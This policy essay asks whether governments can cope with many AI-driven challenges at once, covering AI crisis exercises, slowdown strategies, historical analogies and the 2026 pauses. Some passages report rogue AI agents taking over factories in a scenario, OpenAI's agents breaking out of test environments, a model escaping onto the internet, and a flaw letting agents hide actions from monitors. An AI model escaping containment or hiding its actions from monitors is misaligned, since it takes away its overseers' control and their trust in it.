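History can't settle whether governments will cope with several AI-driven challenges at once. People could argue that governments have always coped somehow, or that they always fail when too much happens at once, but both arguments assume that AI leaves the relevant mechanisms unchanged.

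The opposite mistake is to dismiss the past because "this time is different". Even if AI changes a great deal, a cabinet will still have limited time. Setting history aside also doesn't show that the risk is low, so people would still have to estimate it some other way.

A better approach is to give history partial weight. Suppose past cases suggest an 80% chance that six simultaneous challenges would overwhelm a government. Someone who thinks the mechanism has a 50% chance of carrying over, and who would estimate the risk at 30% if it doesn't, should put the overall risk at 55%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation shows how two people could accept the same history and reach different estimates because they disagree about how likely the mechanism is to carry over.

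History should be a better guide to the next year or two than to a period in which AI does most of a ministry's analysis. In the British trials, AI saved officials less than half an hour a day, so officials today probably still work much as they did in 2020.

When neither view is clearly right, it can help to look for decisions that don't depend on choosing between them. Lempert's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* recommends this approach when experts are sure to be surprised. Analysts compare several models of the future and look for measures that would work reasonably well in all of them. For example, if a plan works only when AI advisers double a cabinet's capacity, the cabinet should know that before adopting it.

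### Crisis exercises with AI scenarios

Khosrowi suggests asking people with relevant knowledge how they would respond to a change that has never happened. He warns that they may be overconfident or have reasons to mislead. A crisis exercise also has such people discuss a decision under some time pressure. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises driven by advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

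*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

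In the first half, participants focused on who had attacked, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. They also looked for measures that made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

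Many of their other ideas depended on capabilities they weren't sure the government had. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but didn't know which ones those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They considered ways to stop the rogue AI, ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what the public should do, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines.

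*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a different scenario in the same series, describes ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while several countries and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to weigh restrictions on AI models against action aimed at particular groups. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

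European officials faced a scenario closer to current events. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. Then a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

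Without an agreed definition of a national AI crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on its developer. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

These exercises suggest that a lack of information could delay a response before the number of crises becomes a problem. AI might help, for example by tracing an attack, but officials would need to trust it. The scenarios' designers created some of this uncertainty. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, and participants unsurprisingly wanted to know it. The exercise is better evidence of how people act when they are uncertain than of how often they would be uncertain in a real crisis.

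The participants also differed from a typical cabinet. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, and analysts filled the rest. One run had a single official among its 12 participants, while another had only officials. RAND also chose people partly for their interest in AI, and a real cabinet might understand much less about it.

Above all, the exercises did not test overload. Each run of Robot Insurgency lasted two hours and presented one unfolding crisis, without AI advisers. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, but participants were told to assume that technology and its vulnerabilities would be much the same as today. They did not have to deal with five other challenges, wait months for a legislature, or live with the consequences of a mistake. They could list the tools they wanted, but the exercises could not show whether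 those tools would have worked.

Some other exercises combine more problems. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants faced a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possible discovery of AGI. That is closer to a common-cause cluster, but a single exercise with several problems cannot show how the same participants would have done with only one problem. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, presents its findings as preliminary.

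CNA, another American research organisation, warns that a single large, complex wargame is a poor way to test a hypothesis, and that smaller games that organisers can repeat under controlled conditions are more suitable. Smith and colleagues suggest giving participants in future runs better tools for tracing the attack, which could show whether those tools change their decisions.

A similar design could test overload. Organisers could randomly assign some groups one crisis and others three, and have independent judges rate their decisions. If the extra crises raised the share of groups that made a serious mistake from 30% to 60%, about 40 groups of each kind would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test with AI advisers could show how much of the damage the advisers prevented. These tests would provide better evidence about attention during a short meeting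 than any now available, but they couldn't reproduce the exhaustion, depleted budgets and political conflict that build up over years.

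## Acting on the common cause instead of on each challenge

Slowing a shared driver delays every challenge that depends on it. In the earlier example, twelve AI-driven challenges arrive over four years and each takes two years to handle, so an average of six are open at once. If AI progress were half as fast and the twelve arrived over eight years, the average would fall to three, and the chance of four or more being open at a given moment would fall from 85% to 35%. To get the same result without slowing AI progress, governments would have to halve the handling time of all twelve.

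Governments have no such opportunity when challenges cluster by coincidence. If the twelve challenges had separate causes, preventing one challenge would reduce the average load only from 6 to 5.5, and governments would have to prevent six to reduce it to 3.

Slowing the driver also delays challenges that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they depend on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for improving officials' decision-making, which would help with unforeseen challenges whatever their cause. Acting on a common cause could also change when the challenges arrive.

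Halving the load is close to the best case. A slowdown would delay challenges that depend mostly on factories or legislation less than those that depend on AI capability. All twelve challenges would still arrive eventually, so a slowdown would spread the work out without reducing it.

### Slowing, staggering and steering

Governments and companies can slow the driver itself, stagger its effects, or steer it so that defences come first.

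MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could slow down during the most dangerous period if it had first built a large lead. Rules that are worthwhile for other reasons, such as compulsory safety tests before a model's release, could also reduce the peak speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they might favour the countries that ignored them.

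Companies can stagger the effects of a model by releasing it to a few users first or by withholding some of its abilities. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

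Staggering the twelve challenges within the same four years doesn't change the average load, but mainly makes the worst peaks rarer. In the earlier comparison, nine or more challenges were open about half as often when they arrived singly as when they came in groups of three. But a government that can handle only three at once would be overloaded more often, because it would lose the quiet periods between groups. To help that government, companies would have to delay some challenges beyond the four years. Restricted release also doesn't address dangers inside the company, and most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

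The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls steering *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the order in which AI applications appear is not fixed, because it depends heavily on which projects companies fund.

The order in which AI tools arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. In the earlier blackout example, a repair tool that arrived six months after the attack tool left a 40% chance of a blackout. If AI progress were half as fast, the gap would grow to a year and the chance would rise to about 56%. Slowing all AI progress equally would therefore make this particular danger worse, while having the repair tool arrive before the attack tool would remove it.

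Steering is difficult when the same ability serves both attack and defence. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments this autumn, and that they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. An attacker with the same agents could have found it too, so the defenders' advantage came from looking first. The root cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but the developers released an updated version only after OpenAI reported the flaw.

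### Starting earlier to lower the peak

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner, which is close to the opposite of delaying it. AI improves through better software and more computing hardware, and the amount of hardware limits how far better software alone can take it. If researchers make many of the software improvements now, fewer will remain for AI to make in a rush later.

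Suppose the twelve challenges would otherwise arrive between 2032 and 2036. If the process began in 2028 and still ended in 2036, they would arrive over eight years and the average load would be three instead of six. People would also have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions.

The drawback is that the first challenges would arrive four years sooner, when governments had prepared less. The plan would fail if better software sped up the research that followed, because the peak would be just as high and come earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate which effect is larger. They wrote in early 2025, and METR has since found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, so further acceleration might now add to the peak instead of spreading it out.

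### What a slowdown would cost, and whether it could work

Slowing AI would also slow its benefits. If four years of progress took eight, new medical treatments would arrive two years later on average, and some people would die waiting for them. But a delay only postpones most benefits, while a mistake such as allowing a permanent dictatorship could remove them for good. If the benefits would last a hundred years, a two-year delay loses about 2% of them. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the benefits permanently by more than two percentage points. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today would require a larger reduction, and nobody has measured how much extra time would reduce the risk.

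Rivals are a harder problem. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States used up its whole lead over China, four years of progress would take four and a half to five years. The average load would fall from 6 to about 5, whereas doubling the time would reduce it to 3.

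Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, whom he quotes, considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

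*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, explains why an agreement is so difficult. The United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights. Inspectors might be able to count chips in data centres without seeing the weights, but that would reveal less about what a company was training. The two countries agreed in September to begin a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*), but neither measure limits anyone's progress on AI.

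Enforcement could also worsen one of the challenges it is meant to address, the concentration of power. Whoever decides which companies may train a frontier model could favour loyal ones, and large companies could use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Critics already accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its own position, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. Public debate protects against capture only while people pay attention, so courts that can overturn the regulator's decisions would be a more durable safeguard.

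A pause could also make later progress more abrupt, because companies can keep installing chips while they aren't training new models. If hardware kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, a company would have about six times as much after a two-year pause and might then make several steps' worth of progress at once, bunching the challenges together again. After a six-week pause, it would have only about 11% more, so the objection applies mainly to long pauses. A limit that rises gradually would avoid much of the problem.

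### Textile machines, ozone and greenhouse gases

Governments have tried to restrict a powerful technology or its by-products before, with very different results.

| Driver | Who controlled it | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | Many mechanics who knew the designs | None as productive | It spread abroad despite Britain's export ban |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | A small number of chemical companies | Available within several years | Countries have phased out about 99% |
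| Greenhouse gases | Nearly every business and household | Expensive until recently | Fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide are over 60% higher than in 1990 |

In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Parliament wanted to keep the country's lead, not to slow industrialization for safety, but the bans still tested whether a government could contain a technology. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, memorized the designs and left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 his machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Smugglers also carried out machine parts. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824, allowed some machines to be exported under licence from 1825, and ended the ban on machinery exports in 1843. By then foreign workshops were making their own machines, and British manufacturers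 wanted to compete for those workshops' customers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Producers expected to sell substitutes, so a ban did not threaten their whole business. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. It gave poorer countries more time to comply, and members later set up a fund to help those countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

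The Montreal Protocol is the best historical example of acting on a common cause. Ozone loss lets through more ultraviolet light, which increases skin cancer and eye disease and damages crops. The treaty reduced all of these risks by phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. CFCs also trap heat, so the treaty slowed global warming, although that was not its purpose.

Greenhouse gases also cause many harms through one process, but limits on them have worked much less well. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so a strict limit would have affected almost everything people do. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Making alternatives cheaper, which is closer to steering technology than to slowing it, has since done much of what the targets could not. The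 cost of solar power fell by more than 80% in the 2010s, partly because of German and Chinese subsidies, and many countries now build solar plants because they are cheap.

AI has something in common with all three cases. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or train the most capable models, which makes AI development easier to control, as with CFCs. But finished models are even easier to copy than spinning machines, and, as with fossil fuels, a strict limit would mean giving up large benefits because there is no good substitute for the most capable systems. Limiting the training of new models therefore looks more feasible than limiting the spread of existing ones, provided that the main countries agree.

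### How long the pauses of 2026 lasted

AI companies slowed some of their own work three times in the second half of 2026. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial, error and reward, usually after *pretraining*, the first stage, when it learns from a very large body of data.

| Action | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release (summer) | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
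| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models (September) | 11 days | Tests of its defences |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and product releases |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing power for the work it covers. This requirement slows development for longer than the pause did, but if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, about ten weeks of growth would supply the extra computing power.

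OpenAI paused training in September after a research model escaped onto the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI's agents had found several ways out and staff had closed them. Later that month, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported a flaw, found in an earlier review, that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

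Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic was therefore redirecting its work as well as slowing down. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

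Outsiders can't easily verify the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The techtrenches.dev post raises this objection but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The post adds that customers noticed little, because Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

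The pauses were too short to change the overall load much. Delaying everything in the twelve-challenge example by six weeks would reduce the average from 6 to about 5.8. The pauses were more useful for fixing specific security problems, as OpenAI did in September.

They also depended on the companies' goodwill. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could use that condition to avoid pausing most of the time. In November Anthropic went further than its policy seemed to require, but it could do less next time.

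### The letter, the essays and the accord

Many AI company employees want governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but argued that society may need the option and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone.

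On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that a slowdown was needed, and his company would sell fewer chips if development slowed.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed federal laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with the same access as employees. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with exceptions for safety and security work.

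A rough calculation shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait would stretch four years of progress to about four and a half and reduce the average load from 6 to 5.4. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to between six and seven years and reduce the load to between 4 and 3.4. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

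Amodei also wants the law to directly control how fast the most capable models advance. It could cap the computing power companies use to improve AI, or ban them from training and releasing models above a certain ability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the ban, and would leave the exact threshold to a regulator. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. The leaders did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

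The US government has taken a different course. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. IANS reports that the one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements. It also sets no limit on the pace of development. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

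The accord has since gained some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to the news channel CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Good audits could shorten handling times by revealing dangers sooner. They would slow the driver only if a company stopped work because of what the auditors found.

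### Would a crisis make action likelier?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding international limits may become possible only after an AI crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 led to international safety rules, the financial crisis of 2007–08 to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital requirements for banks, and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. They warn that the response to a crisis can also be disjointed, as it was with Covid-19.

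These cases show that crises can lead to new rules, but not how often they do, because they were chosen to draw lessons about crisis response. The Montreal Protocol is a partial counterexample, because governments agreed to it before ozone loss had caused sudden harm to many people, though the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica helped.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of Wilkinson and colleagues' argument. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI had paused some of its training, the largest companies had endorsed a slower pace, and six had signed the accord. By early December, none of this had led to a binding US limit. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the attack did too little damage, and they may be right. But unless they specify in advance how large a crisis has to be, their argument is consistent with either outcome.

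Waiting for a crisis before acting is especially risky when challenges share a cause, because the first one is a sign that others may be close. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took two years and five months to negotiate. At three challenges a year, about seven more would arrive in that time. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions within five months, on reporting nuclear accidents and helping affected countries. At that speed, only one or two more challenges would arrive, but those conventions required much less of governments than a limit on AI would.

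To save time, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing before a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on unacceptable risks and writing procedures for shutting down models. Chatham House suggests leaving decisions about enforcement and cost-sharing until governments are ready to approve a treaty. That would make drafting easier, but governments are most likely to disagree about those decisions, so a treaty drafted in advance might save less time than it seems.
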